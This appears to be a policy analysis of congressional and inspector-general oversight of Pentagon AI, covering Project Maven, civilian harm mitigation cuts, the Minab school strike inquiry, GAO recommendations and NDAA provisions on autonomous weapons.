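Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 50,000 a year later. By September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

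### The 2022 evaluation of Maven's contracts

Between September 2018 and February 2020, Maven's managers and an Army contracting office awarded four contracts and one cooperative agreement, which is closer to a research grant. ECS Federal received three of the contracts and MORSE Corporation received one, while a group led by Carnegie Mellon University received the agreement. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined whether officials had supervised this work according to federal and Pentagon rules.

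The evaluators found that officials had monitored Project Maven's contractors. Officials met the contractors every week, reviewed their finances in detail and checked the algorithms' performance after each round of testing. Maven's own chief was the technical monitor for all five awards. An Army official said the chief spent considerable time on this because few people in the department understood AI development.

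However, the Maven team had not written down its methods. It had created its own metrics and procedures because the department's existing ones did not suit AI. That worked while the same people ran Maven, but the Pentagon was about to hand the program to another organization. Suppose the team had learned to ask for separate results for fog and clear weather. A new manager who had only the contract might not ask for them, and could accept a good average that hid poor results in fog.

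The inspector general made two recommendations:

- **Write down the procedures.** In October 2021 the team supplied a description of roles, a standard operating procedure and a buying guide. The inspector general closed the recommendation before publishing the report.
- **Review whether other programs should adopt Maven's methods.** The assistant secretary for acquisition agreed, but an undated DoD OIG entry lists the recommendation as open.

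GAO's 2026 study of AI purchases suggests that the second problem persisted, since Pentagon policy still did not require Maven's managers to share what they had learned. The 2022 evaluation is good evidence about contract management, but the evaluators did not test whether the software recognized the right objects. They also made no site visits because of the pandemic, and relied on teleconferences and documents instead.

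### The classified evaluation of 2026

The handover in December 2022 split the program between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took the part that analyzes imagery, and the CDAO, which took the rest. In September 2024 the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NGA announced a joint evaluation of how well the NGA had integrated Maven into its own work and supplied it to the rest of the military. The DoD inspector general chose the subject without a request from Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*.

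The evaluators issued their report on February 10, 2026. The DoD Inspector General lists it as classified, with no redacted version. The fullest public account is a short summary in the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) by the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). According to the summary, NGA had made "significant progress" integrating Maven, in line with DoD policy, and its analysts and the combatant commands had begun using it.

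The evaluators also found a problem outside their original question: the agency had no formal process for prioritizing, standardizing and maintaining Maven's AI capabilities. The evaluators recommended a written process with milestones, a maintenance plan and a way for users to submit their needs. DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, the public entry for the report, lists one open recommendation, whose text is withheld as classified.

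This resembles the 2022 finding, except that the earlier gap was in monitoring contractors rather than in choosing and maintaining capabilities. The summary does not show whether the missing process delayed a correction that troops needed, and it gives no accuracy figures. The CDAO paid for the Smart System's licenses and managed its text functions, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the evaluators examined the software commanders use to order strikes.

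The war on Iran began 18 days after the inspectors general issued the report. On March 9, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the CDAO 30 days to take over the Smart System and said the system would become a program of record, an established program in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg tied the system's future to the effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. According to CSIS, GAO found in April 2025 that this effort lacked a guiding framework and did not track progress toward concrete goals.

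### Cuts to the civilian harm program

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan to reduce civilian harm in all its operations, with or without AI. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of fiscal 2025. It called for better information about civilians near targets and for training "red teams" to challenge assumptions before a strike. It also provided for a database of civilian harm and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires the department to operate.

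By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives, according to DoD OIG (2026), whose May evaluation gives both counts, and had partly completed the others. It did not finish any of them by the deadline. In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary had each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. The Defense Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway:

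- The committee in charge of the plan had not met since December 2024.
- The Army stopped funding the database, which was due to open on October 1, 2025, and the red-team instructors.
- The center lost many of its staff and leaders.
- Many specialists at the commands left or moved to other jobs, and one command had largely given up the work by March 2025.

The plan had problems before the cuts. Most components struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024. An official said the data in the committee's tracking tool, which was on the Advana platform, was incomplete and inaccurate. Policy officials refused to let the evaluators use the tool or observe a committee meeting.

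The evaluators warned that the department might not be complying with the law, which requires it to have a civilian casualty policy and to follow it. They recommended a plan for compliance, but the under secretary for policy saw no need for one, arguing that the department had named a responsible official and that the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general listed that recommendation as unresolved, along with another to the Joint Staff about sharing guidance and training materials. The Joint Staff disputed some of the findings, but the evaluators said it offered no further evidence.

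The Intercept (2026) reported that a former chief of harm assessments at the center thought the evaluation was too lenient and called it a "whitewash". The evaluation was not about AI, and its fieldwork ended in September 2025, five months before the war. It is therefore strong evidence that the military had fewer people and tools for protecting civilians when the war began, but not that the cuts caused a particular strike. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands had told the evaluators that such cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties.

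### Maven in the war on Iran

The civilian harm evaluation is dated May 13, and Stanley testified the next day. He told the subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement, he said the time to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, which may refer to a different task. He considered it settled that the technology works and wanted to extend it to more than three million users. His written statement contains no error rate and does not mention civilian casualties.

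On the same day, the US commander overseeing the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept. The database that the Army had stopped funding could have helped corroborate them.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have confirmed the Pentagon used the Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before the system. That is an average of one every 86 seconds or less. If an analyst needed an hour to check whether each site was still in military use, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 people working one eight-hour shift each. Planners can do such checks before a war starts, so the pace of the strikes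 alone does not show that anyone rushed the checks.

The best public evidence of the system's efficiency comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using it matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises can measure a team's speed, but they are a poor test of whether a wartime target list is out of date.

Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. With 13,000 targets, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 13 mistakes, and one in a hundred would mean 130. Nobody has published error rates for Maven or for human analysts working without it, so the software may reduce mistakes per strike while the larger number of strikes increases the total.

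### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under the age of 12, according to Air Force Times. Other reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 175. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

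President Trump at one point said Iran was responsible for the strike. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that US officials briefed on the military's inquiry had described a preliminary finding that the United States carried out the strike using outdated information. The officials did not yet know why the information was outdated or who had failed to verify it. They spoke anonymously, but other news organizations later reported the same main point.

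It is less clear how the error got through. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the strike's planners because the systems were not connected. This partly supports using software like Maven, which is meant to bring scattered information together. But connecting systems helps only if someone adds the right records and the software alerts planners when records conflict.

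Accounts of AI's role in the Iranian school strike differ. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the article notes that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes that investigation, but the headline blames AI without mentioning the other factors the officials listed.

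Both accounts could be true. People may have left a wrong entry in the records, and planners may then have trusted a system that presented it as a valid target. Even perfect computer vision might not have helped, because recognizing a building from above does not reveal who uses it.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Nothing published so far contradicts that, since over-reliance on the software is different from a fault in it. But the lack of public evidence only weakly supports the company while the inquiry and the system's records remain secret.

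Claude's role is also uncertain. Early reports said it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the school. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

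On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school in Iran as a target. In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26.

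### What outsiders can check

People without a security clearance can learn a good deal about where missiles landed, but very little about how the software contributed.

| Question | Public evidence | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the building in Minab a school? | Satellite images and the school's website | The public evidence is enough |
| Why did US planners treat it as military? | Press accounts, mostly from anonymous officials | The Pentagon's inquiry |
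| Did Maven suggest it as a target? | No published finding | The inquiry or the system's records |
| How often does Maven mislabel objects in combat? | No published figure | Test results and reviews of past strikes |
| How well has the geospatial agency managed Maven? | A short summary | The classified evaluation |

Other reviews may be relevant, but their objectives are classified, so outsiders cannot tell. In March 2026, the geospatial agency's inspector general began preparing two management alerts, one on the agency's support for targeting and the other on its support for combatant commands. In June, DoW OIG (2026) announced an evaluation of an unnamed program. Members of Congress can seek access to classified reports, but they cannot use the details to explain a vote or a hearing question to the public.

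Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If an enemy knew that Maven often missed vehicles under netting, for example, it would hide more vehicles that way. But the Pentagon could publish totals without revealing targets or weaknesses. It could report how many targets the software suggested, what share analysts rejected, how long they spent on each, and how many strikes investigators later judged mistaken.

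A low rejection rate could mean that the software is accurate or that analysts are approving its suggestions without much thought. The Pentagon could find out which by planting errors during exercises, such as a school labeled as a barracks, and counting how many the analysts catch. Counting mistaken strikes would also require consistent records of civilian harm from every command, which the unfinished database was supposed to provide.

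## What the Pentagon and Congress do with the findings

Five GAO reviews of AI since 2022 made 17 recommendations to the Pentagon, and ten were still open in late 2026. The table lists these recommendations and those from two public evaluations by the DoD inspector general. It leaves out the audits of weapons testing, Navy drones and Advana, which cover AI only in part.

| Report | Subject | Made to the Pentagon | Pentagon's answer | Still open | Latest status |
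|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022 | Strategies, inventory, cooperation | 7 | Agreed with all | 1 | August 2026 |
| GAO, June 2023 | Guidance for buying AI | 4 | Agreed with all | 3 | December 2026 |
| GAO, December 2023 | AI workforce | 3 | Partly agreed with all | 3 | September 2025; May 2026 for two |
| GAO, April 2026 | Lessons from AI purchases | 1 | Agreed | 1 | July 2026 |
| GAO, October 2026 | Responsible AI | 2 | Agreed with both | 2 | October 2026 |
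| Inspector general, 2022 | Maven's contracts | 2 | Agreed with both | 1 | Undated |
| Inspector general, November 2024 | The CDAO's governance of AI | At least 2 | Acted on one, offered a remedy for another | At least 1 | June 2026 |

The Pentagon's response to a GAO recommendation doesn't reliably predict whether the department will carry it out. It fully agreed with 14 of GAO's 17 recommendations, but seven of those are still open. It partly agreed with the other three, which concern the AI workforce. All three are still open, even though the department told GAO in August 2024 that it now fully agreed with one of them.

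### How this compares with GAO's usual rate

GAO judges agencies by the share of its recommendations they have carried out after five years. In January 2026 that share was 77 percent across the government and 67 percent at the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Hegseth dated July 28. The department then had 1,567 open recommendations on all subjects, and GAO considered 53 of them priorities.

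The Pentagon also trailed the government as a whole on an earlier version of this measure, which used a four-year window. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* for 2024 put the government at 75 percent and the Pentagon at 69 percent. The newer measure allows an extra year, which should raise the share, but the Pentagon's share fell by two points. The two figures cover different sets of recommendations, so the department may not have slowed down. Its open recommendations have increased, however, from 1,447 in June 2024 to 1,567 in July 2026.

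None of the AI recommendations is five years old yet. The department has carried out six of the seven from March 2022, or 86 percent, which is already above both averages. GAO has closed at most one of the seven from 2023. The department would have to carry out at least four more of those by the end of 2028 to reach its usual 67 percent.

### What GAO accepts as done

GAO can close a recommendation after the department drops the project involved. In 2022, GAO asked for a plan to develop the Joint Common Foundation, the shared platform for building AI, and to bring users onto it. The department wrote a roadmap, but in September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that the department had stopped supporting the platform and users had adopted alternatives. GAO counts the recommendation as implemented.

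GAO also asked for guidance that would include performance indicators for AI. It closed that recommendation because the 2023 AI strategy promised indicators and the 2024 guidance described a process for developing them, so the closure does not show that anyone has used an indicator to judge an AI project. GAO closed its recommendation on what future AI strategies should contain based on the 2023 strategy, so that closure does not show that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy meets the same standard.

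Most of the closed recommendations were for a document that one office could write, such as a strategy, a roadmap or a memo on terms. The older open ones require several organizations to agree. In September 2024, for example, officials told GAO that a "capstone" directive defining each component's role would follow the CDAO's charter. In August 2026 they were still working on the directive, and the department had moved the office and reopened the charter. Repeated reorganizations can keep restarting this work even if the department never refuses to do it.

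### The inspector general's follow-up

The DoD inspector general is now checking on its own AI recommendations. The June 29, 2026 memo from the DoW Office of Inspector General opened an evaluation to determine the status of open recommendations about AI policy and procedures. It covers five reports:

- a classified evaluation of how intelligence agencies use human language technology, which processes speech and text (August 2023)
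- the evaluation of how the CDAO governs and acquires AI (November 2024)
- two advisories on the department's development of quantum technologies (September 2025 and January 2026)
- the classified evaluation of Maven at the geospatial agency (February 2026)

Of the reports on the list, only the November 2024 evaluation is both public and mainly about AI. Randolph Stone, the assistant inspector general who signed the memo, did not say which of the quantum recommendations concern AI, how many recommendations the team would check or when it would finish. The list omits the 2022 evaluation of Maven's contracts, which still has an open recommendation. It also omits the May 2026 Advana audit, although most of that audit's recommendations were unresolved and AI tools can use Advana's data.

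The evaluators plan to visit the offices responsible for research, personnel and information systems, along with the geospatial agency. Their results could be more reliable than the status notes in GAO's database, which depend heavily on what the department sends GAO. But two of the five reports are classified, so the public may see only part of the results.

### Two audits from request to publication

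Recommendations start late because audits take years. Two GAO reviews show where the time goes.

| Step | Navy autonomy | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Committee asks for the review | House report, 2021 | Senate report, 2024 |
| GAO starts work | January 2023 | September 2024 |
| GAO collects its main evidence | Site visits and over 200 interviews during the audit | Survey from June 12 to August 14, 2025 |
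| Congress gets the report | March 31, 2025 (classified) | October 14, 2026 |
| Public gets the report | June 15, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| From start of work to publication | 41 months | 25 months |

The same House report requested the Navy review and the audit of the AI workforce. GAO published the workforce audit in December 2023, two and a half years before any of the Navy review became public.

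More than a year passed between the House's request and the start of the Navy audit. GAO sent the department a draft in December 2024 and received the Navy's technical comments in March 2025, although departments usually get 30 days at most. After GAO issued the classified report, almost a year passed before it and the department began preparing a public version in March 2026, a gap GAO does not explain. Preparing the public version took about three months.

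By the time GAO released the public version of its report, the Navy had put one executive in charge of robotic systems and Congress had repealed the rule that GAO wanted it to change. The congressional committees could use the classified findings while those decisions were still open, but researchers, companies and voters could not.

The Responsible AI report came out 14 months after its survey closed. In the meantime, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce commercial AI tools. Rogelberg reported that the number of people in the department using such tools rose from about 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026. The survey therefore describes oversight when the department had only a small fraction of its current AI users.

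Some of the delay is needed for accuracy, because a hasty report with errors would be easy to dismiss. But GAO briefed committee staff on its review of the DOT&E cuts a month before publishing its letter. Similar briefings during longer AI audits would get findings to Congress sooner, though not to the public.

### GAO's request that Congress step in

In its October 2026 report, GAO recommended that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. Bot Mutiny identifies these as the recommendations on cooperation and the AI workforce.

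A law would require the department to meet a deadline set by Congress, whereas it can now revise its own estimates. The department's new Barrier Removal Board could not waive the requirement, because it may waive only those that are not in a statute. But if Congress required only "a plan" for the AI workforce, the department could comply by sending another plan like the one from August 2024 and still not know who its AI workers are.

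GAO published its request late in the year's legislative cycle. Both armed services committees had finished their versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA by early July, so members would have to add such a provision in later negotiations or wait for the next bill.

Congress has acted on a suggestion like this before. Months after GAO's classified Navy report, it repealed the rule about who leads the service's purchases of autonomous technology. The timing is consistent with GAO's influence, but no public source shows how much the report affected the decision. The repeal was also easier to carry out than an order to count AI workers, because it took effect without any action by the department.

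### Ordering audits and reports

The Pentagon has argued that Congress, not private companies, should set the limits on military AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, made this argument at a June 2026 event while defending the department's position in its dispute with Anthropic. "Congress is the decider on rules and laws that protect Americans," he said, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026).

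Ordering an audit has been the most dependable of Congress's tools. Committees requested four of the five GAO reviews in the first table through the reports they attach to the yearly defense bill, and GAO delivered all four. A committee can request a review in one paragraph, but the answer may take years. The Senate committee asked about AI acquisition in its report on the fiscal 2021 bill, and GAO answered in two parts, in February 2022 and June 2023.

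Congress can also order the department to report on itself. It has done this for autonomous weapons in three successive defense acts, each adding to the one before:

- The fiscal 2024 act requires the 30-day notice of any change to Directive 3000.09.
- The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver from the directive's senior review.
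- The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and must give the reason, the weapon and how long the department expects the waiver to last.

Together, these reports should show lawmakers which weapons have gone through the senior review, something officials have declined to discuss in public. But *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), points out that the law does not require the department to update the committees if it extends a waiver past the expected date, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later yearly reports. A waiver for an urgent need in one war could therefore last for years without Congress being told about it again.

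### Creating new bodies

The fiscal 2026 act also ordered the Pentagon to set up new groups to govern AI. The most ambitious is the AI Futures Steering Committee, which is supposed to prepare the department for advanced AI and for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. The Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. By January 31, 2027 the committee must send Congress a report that includes:

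- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and for limiting its risks
- a forecast of where the technology is heading
- an analysis of how advanced AI would affect the commands that used it
- a strategy with ethical and technical guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making
- an assessment of what adversaries may do with the technology, and options for countering it

The act requires the committee to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy leaders will delegate the work to people with less power to settle disagreements. They also worry that the resulting report may meet the requirement but postpone the hard questions. Michael's office has a seat on the committee, and at the Hudson event he contrasted his own strategy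 with "committees sitting around trying to debate the finer points of autonomous weapon development".

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has tried to keep the department's attention on the committee. In March 2026 he asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for it. Such pressure will matter more after January, because the committee continues until the end of 2027 but does not have to give Congress anything further after the report.

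A separate team, led by the CDAO, must write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the ethical principles. The team must also create a process for approving AI use cases and decide how closely to examine each model based on the risk of its use. These measures could supply some of what GAO found missing in the components' requirements and monitoring. But Congress set no performance threshold, and the framework is not due until June 2027. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models, troops could be using several generations of them before the framework exists.

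The duty to assess existing systems applies only to "major" ones, meaning those that at least 500 people in the department use each year and that have moved beyond research and testing. The Maven Smart System, with more than 50,000 users, qualifies. A program that 40 planners use to choose aim points would not qualify, although an error in it could do more harm than an error in a chatbot that drafts memos. The threshold keeps the job manageable, and the team could still choose to apply its framework to smaller systems. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask the department how it plans to assess the smaller systems.

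The CDAO must also lead a task force on AI sandboxes, isolated environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. The office was already short of staff and now has to run two more groups.

### Which duties the department has met

The next table shows what is publicly known about each duty.

| Duty | Act | Due | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain changes to Directive 3000.09 | Fiscal 2024 | 30 days after a change | No revised directive published by early December 2026 |
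| Report on lethal autonomous weapons | Fiscal 2025 | Every year through 2029 | Goes to committees; not publicly confirmed |
| Report each waiver of the directive | Fiscal 2026 | 30 days after the waiver | Goes to committees; not publicly confirmed |
| Create the AI Futures Steering Committee | Fiscal 2026 | April 1, 2026 | No public sign of it by June 30, 2026 |
| Create the sandbox task force and brief Congress | Fiscal 2026 | April 1 and August 1, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
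| Create the team to assess AI models | Fiscal 2026 | June 1, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
| Update Congress on security rules for AI contractors | Fiscal 2026 | June 16, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
| Deliver the Steering Committee's report | Fiscal 2026 | January 31, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Finish the framework for assessing models | Fiscal 2026 | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assess the major AI systems | Fiscal 2026 | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

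The act does not require the department to announce that the Steering Committee exists, so the committee could have met in private, and the lack of public confirmation does not mean that the department missed a deadline. Congress can follow the model assessment team more easily, because the department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone. The public still has to rely on members of Congress to complain if a briefing doesn't happen.

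The results are easier to check for two of Congress's older orders, one for an inventory of AI projects and one for a job series covering AI. Congress got a response to both, but neither response gave it the full count it wanted.

### Withholding money

Congress's strongest tool is its control of funding. It can refuse to pay for a program, forbid a particular use of funds or withhold part of an office's budget until an overdue report arrives. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed restricting funds for autonomous weapons, and for certain uses of AI models, among Congress's options. The fiscal 2026 act banned some foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the ban did not limit what the department could do with AI from other suppliers.

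Lawmakers have shown little willingness to pressure the department by cutting its overall budget. In June 2026 Representative Seth Moulton proposed cutting $150 billion from the total in the House committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill. The chairman, Mike Rogers, called full funding "absolutely critical" given the threats the country faces, and the committee did not adopt the cut. The Senate committee also rejected a reduction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

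### How reconciliation weakens these tools

Congress approves ordinary defense spending every year. The NDAA authorizes programs and sets rules for them, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. If the department ignores a reporting requirement, it has to ask the same committees for funds again within months. Lawmakers can then attach a condition to the bill, and the department has a reason to cooperate because it needs the bill to pass.

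A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, so the party in power does not need the other party's votes and has less reason to accept its conditions. Senate rules also let members strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which could include a requirement to test a drone's software or report its failures. The money may stay available for several years, so the department does not have to ask for it again. Once the department has the funds, Congress would usually need a new law to restrict them, which the president could veto.

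AI and autonomy depend on this money more than most defense programs do. Almost $100 billion of the $350 billion that the administration wants through reconciliation is for AI computing and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Suppose the group failed to supply information for the yearly report on autonomous weapons, and Congress withheld a tenth of its regular funding. If the group had received its full request of $54.6 billion, it would lose $100 million, or about 0.2 percent, and could carry on almost as before.

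Representative John Garamendi objected that Congress planned to advance the $350 billion with "far too little specificity, accountability, or meaningful oversight". Congress can put spending categories into a reconciliation law, and committees can still hold hearings and order GAO audits of the money. Multiyear funding also suits projects such as data centers, which take longer than a year to build. But hearings and audits mostly produce information, and Congress has less leverage over the Pentagon if they find problems.

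Congress may not approve the money. Asked at the Hudson event about doubts among lawmakers, including Republicans, Michael said the department would have to manage: "We just won't be able to buy as much and move as fast." In that case, he would consider giving up some expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones. Such trades would have to go through the regular budget, so the committees that write the yearly bills would regain much of their influence over autonomous weapons.

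### What the fiscal 2027 defense bill would add

The committee versions of the next NDAA go further on autonomous weapons than Congress has gone before. The House version would order the department to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09, within a year of enactment. The update would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. If an autonomous boat attacked the wrong ship, investigators should be able to find out who launched it and who was responsible for stopping it.

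The Senate version would write much more of the policy into law, making the rules harder to loosen, since the department can currently rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The Senate text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets a more detailed minimum standard. It does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the review for an urgent military need.

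Detailed laws can become outdated in a field that changes this fast. A testing rule written for today's target recognizers might make little sense for a weapon in 2030, and Congress can be slow to fix its own mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting such provisions expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers have to revisit them, and keeping some power to waive the rules. With an expiry date, though, the safeguards would lapse if Congress failed to renew them.

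Other provisions cover reports on AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department, large-scale use of AI agents, and competition in AI buying. The incident reports could be the most useful to overseers, because audits so far contain little information about how often AI fails in use. Negotiators can change or drop any of these provisions before the final vote.

### Reports to Congress written with AI

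At the Hudson event on June 12, 2026, Michael said staff use GenAI.mil to speed up the reports that Congress requires. He described loading "all the papers" into the tool and having it draft a yearly report, which he said takes five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. He did not name the report.

Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary for science and technology, had told a similar story in April. He said he told a team that had lost staff and owed Congress a report to use GenAI.mil and do its best. About a week later, the team called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Glassman did not identify the report either, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones. He also doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the time AI saves.

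If each of the roughly 1,400 reports that Congress required in 2020 had taken 195 fewer hours, the department would have saved 273,000 hours that year, the work of about 130 full-time employees. That is an upper-end guess based on one example. The savings would be small compared with the department's loss of civilian staff in 2025, but they could determine whether a short-staffed office meets a deadline. Reports that took less time would also weaken the argument that Congress burdens the Pentagon with too many of them.

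The risk of using AI to draft a report for Congress depends on what the report is for. If Congress wants a summary of existing records, an AI draft checked by someone who knows the subject may be as good as a report written without AI. But lawmakers often order a report so that officials will gather new information. To report on waivers for autonomous weapons, someone has to ask each service which weapons it has and check the answers. A model working from the papers it receives might produce a fluent report that leaves out a waiver nobody had filed.

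Errors are also harder to catch when nobody on the staff has done the underlying work. When asked about AI's mistakes, Michael said the department offers training and has written policies with guardrails, much as it does for web browsers. Those policies govern how employees use the tool, but they do not give Congress a way to check a particular report. Congress could require the department to name the official who verified a report's facts and to keep the source documents for GAO. An auditor could then trace a sample of claims back to the records, as GAO already does with other evidence.

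## Whether legislatures could oversee advanced AI

The Pentagon audits invite a pessimistic argument about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. It runs as follows:

1. Congress has more money, law and staff for overseeing defense than for any other part of the government.
2. Even there, it has no full count of AI systems, no reliable figure for their cost and few timely test results.
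3. Advanced AI is harder to oversee than most of what the Pentagon has bought so far.
4. Congress would therefore do worse with advanced AI.

This is an inference from one department to a whole industry, and the premises are weaker than they look.

### Is defense the best case?

Congress has unusual power over defense. Basumallik and colleagues describe the NDAA as one of the few bills that must pass every year, so lawmakers can write new rules annually. The Pentagon also has its own inspector general and an independent office for operational testing. GAO's acting head told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that the agency expects to keep evaluating the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs, on which the department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027*).

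Overseers need information as well as resources. The Pentagon keeps many programs secret, and its accounts have failed every recent audit. Congress gives civilian agencies far less attention, yet they must report their AI use cases for a combined public inventory, and the Pentagon does not have to.

The Pentagon is exempt from the yearly inventory that civilian agencies must report, so it may be an unusually hard case and a poor guide to how well Congress would oversee AI elsewhere. The civilian inventory has faults, but it suggests that a clear duty to report every year matters at least as much as the size of the committee staff. Congress could end the Pentagon's exemption, with secret systems listed in a classified annex.

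### The British Parliament's inquiries

If oversight were difficult only because of American politics or the Pentagon's size, other legislatures should find it easier. Two committees of the UK Parliament have looked into military AI.

The House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, and it published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The committee criticized the Ministry of Defence for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon. It also argued that Parliament cannot do its job unless it gets information early enough to anticipate problems. In its early 2024 reply, the government still declined to adopt a definition.

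In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee published a report on AI capacity and expertise in British defense. It found that the ministry had yet to put its ambitions for AI into practice and pointed to weaknesses in data, digital infrastructure and skills. GAO had found much the same at the Pentagon.

The British inquiries were quicker in some respects. The Lords committee finished in under a year, while GAO's review of Responsible AI took 25 months. British departments are supposed to answer a committee within about two months, while American agencies have 180 days to answer GAO. But the committees relied mostly on written submissions and hearings. GAO examined ten use cases, whereas the committees did not examine individual projects or try to count the ministry's AI systems. The ministry also decides how much secret material the Defence Committee sees.

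Two countries are a small sample, and the British ministry works closely with the Pentagon, so the similarity may not be a coincidence. The similarity still makes a purely American explanation less plausible.

### Missing paperwork and missing measurements

Since 2022, GAO has made 17 AI recommendations to the Pentagon, calling for guidance, definitions, a charter, job codes and plans. The department could carry out every one without a scientific advance. On this evidence, Congress lacks a count of AI workers because offices have not entered the job codes, and firmer pressure might get them to do so.

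The audits also provided some of the oversight that pessimists think Congress cannot provide. GAO found the gaps in the AI inventory within months of the department compiling it. In 2023 it warned Congress that the Pentagon could not identify its AI workforce. Two years later, the department cut its civilian staff without knowing how many AI specialists it was losing.

Most of the gaps the auditors found are administrative, but this doesn't show that most of the gaps in the programs are. Auditors who work from documents and interviews, and rarely test a model themselves, will mostly find problems with documents and with who is responsible for what.

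If the Pentagon did everything GAO has asked, Congress would have a list of AI systems and their costs, and job codes would identify the staff who look after them. A member of Congress who wanted to know how often one of those systems picks the wrong target could use the list to find out whom to ask. But getting an answer would depend on whether anyone had run enough trials under the right conditions.

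This kind of gap is likely to be larger for advanced AI, because a general-purpose model has no single task on which to measure its failure rate. Government testers can still find flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found "vulnerabilities in every system [it] tested", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Finding a vulnerability is easier than showing that none remains. The institute belongs to the executive branch, so Parliament depends on it for such results.

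### Audits that take years

The most convincing argument for pessimism is that oversight is too slow. While GAO was reviewing Responsible AI, the Pentagon signed contracts with four leading AI companies, cut off one of them and, by May 2026, had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

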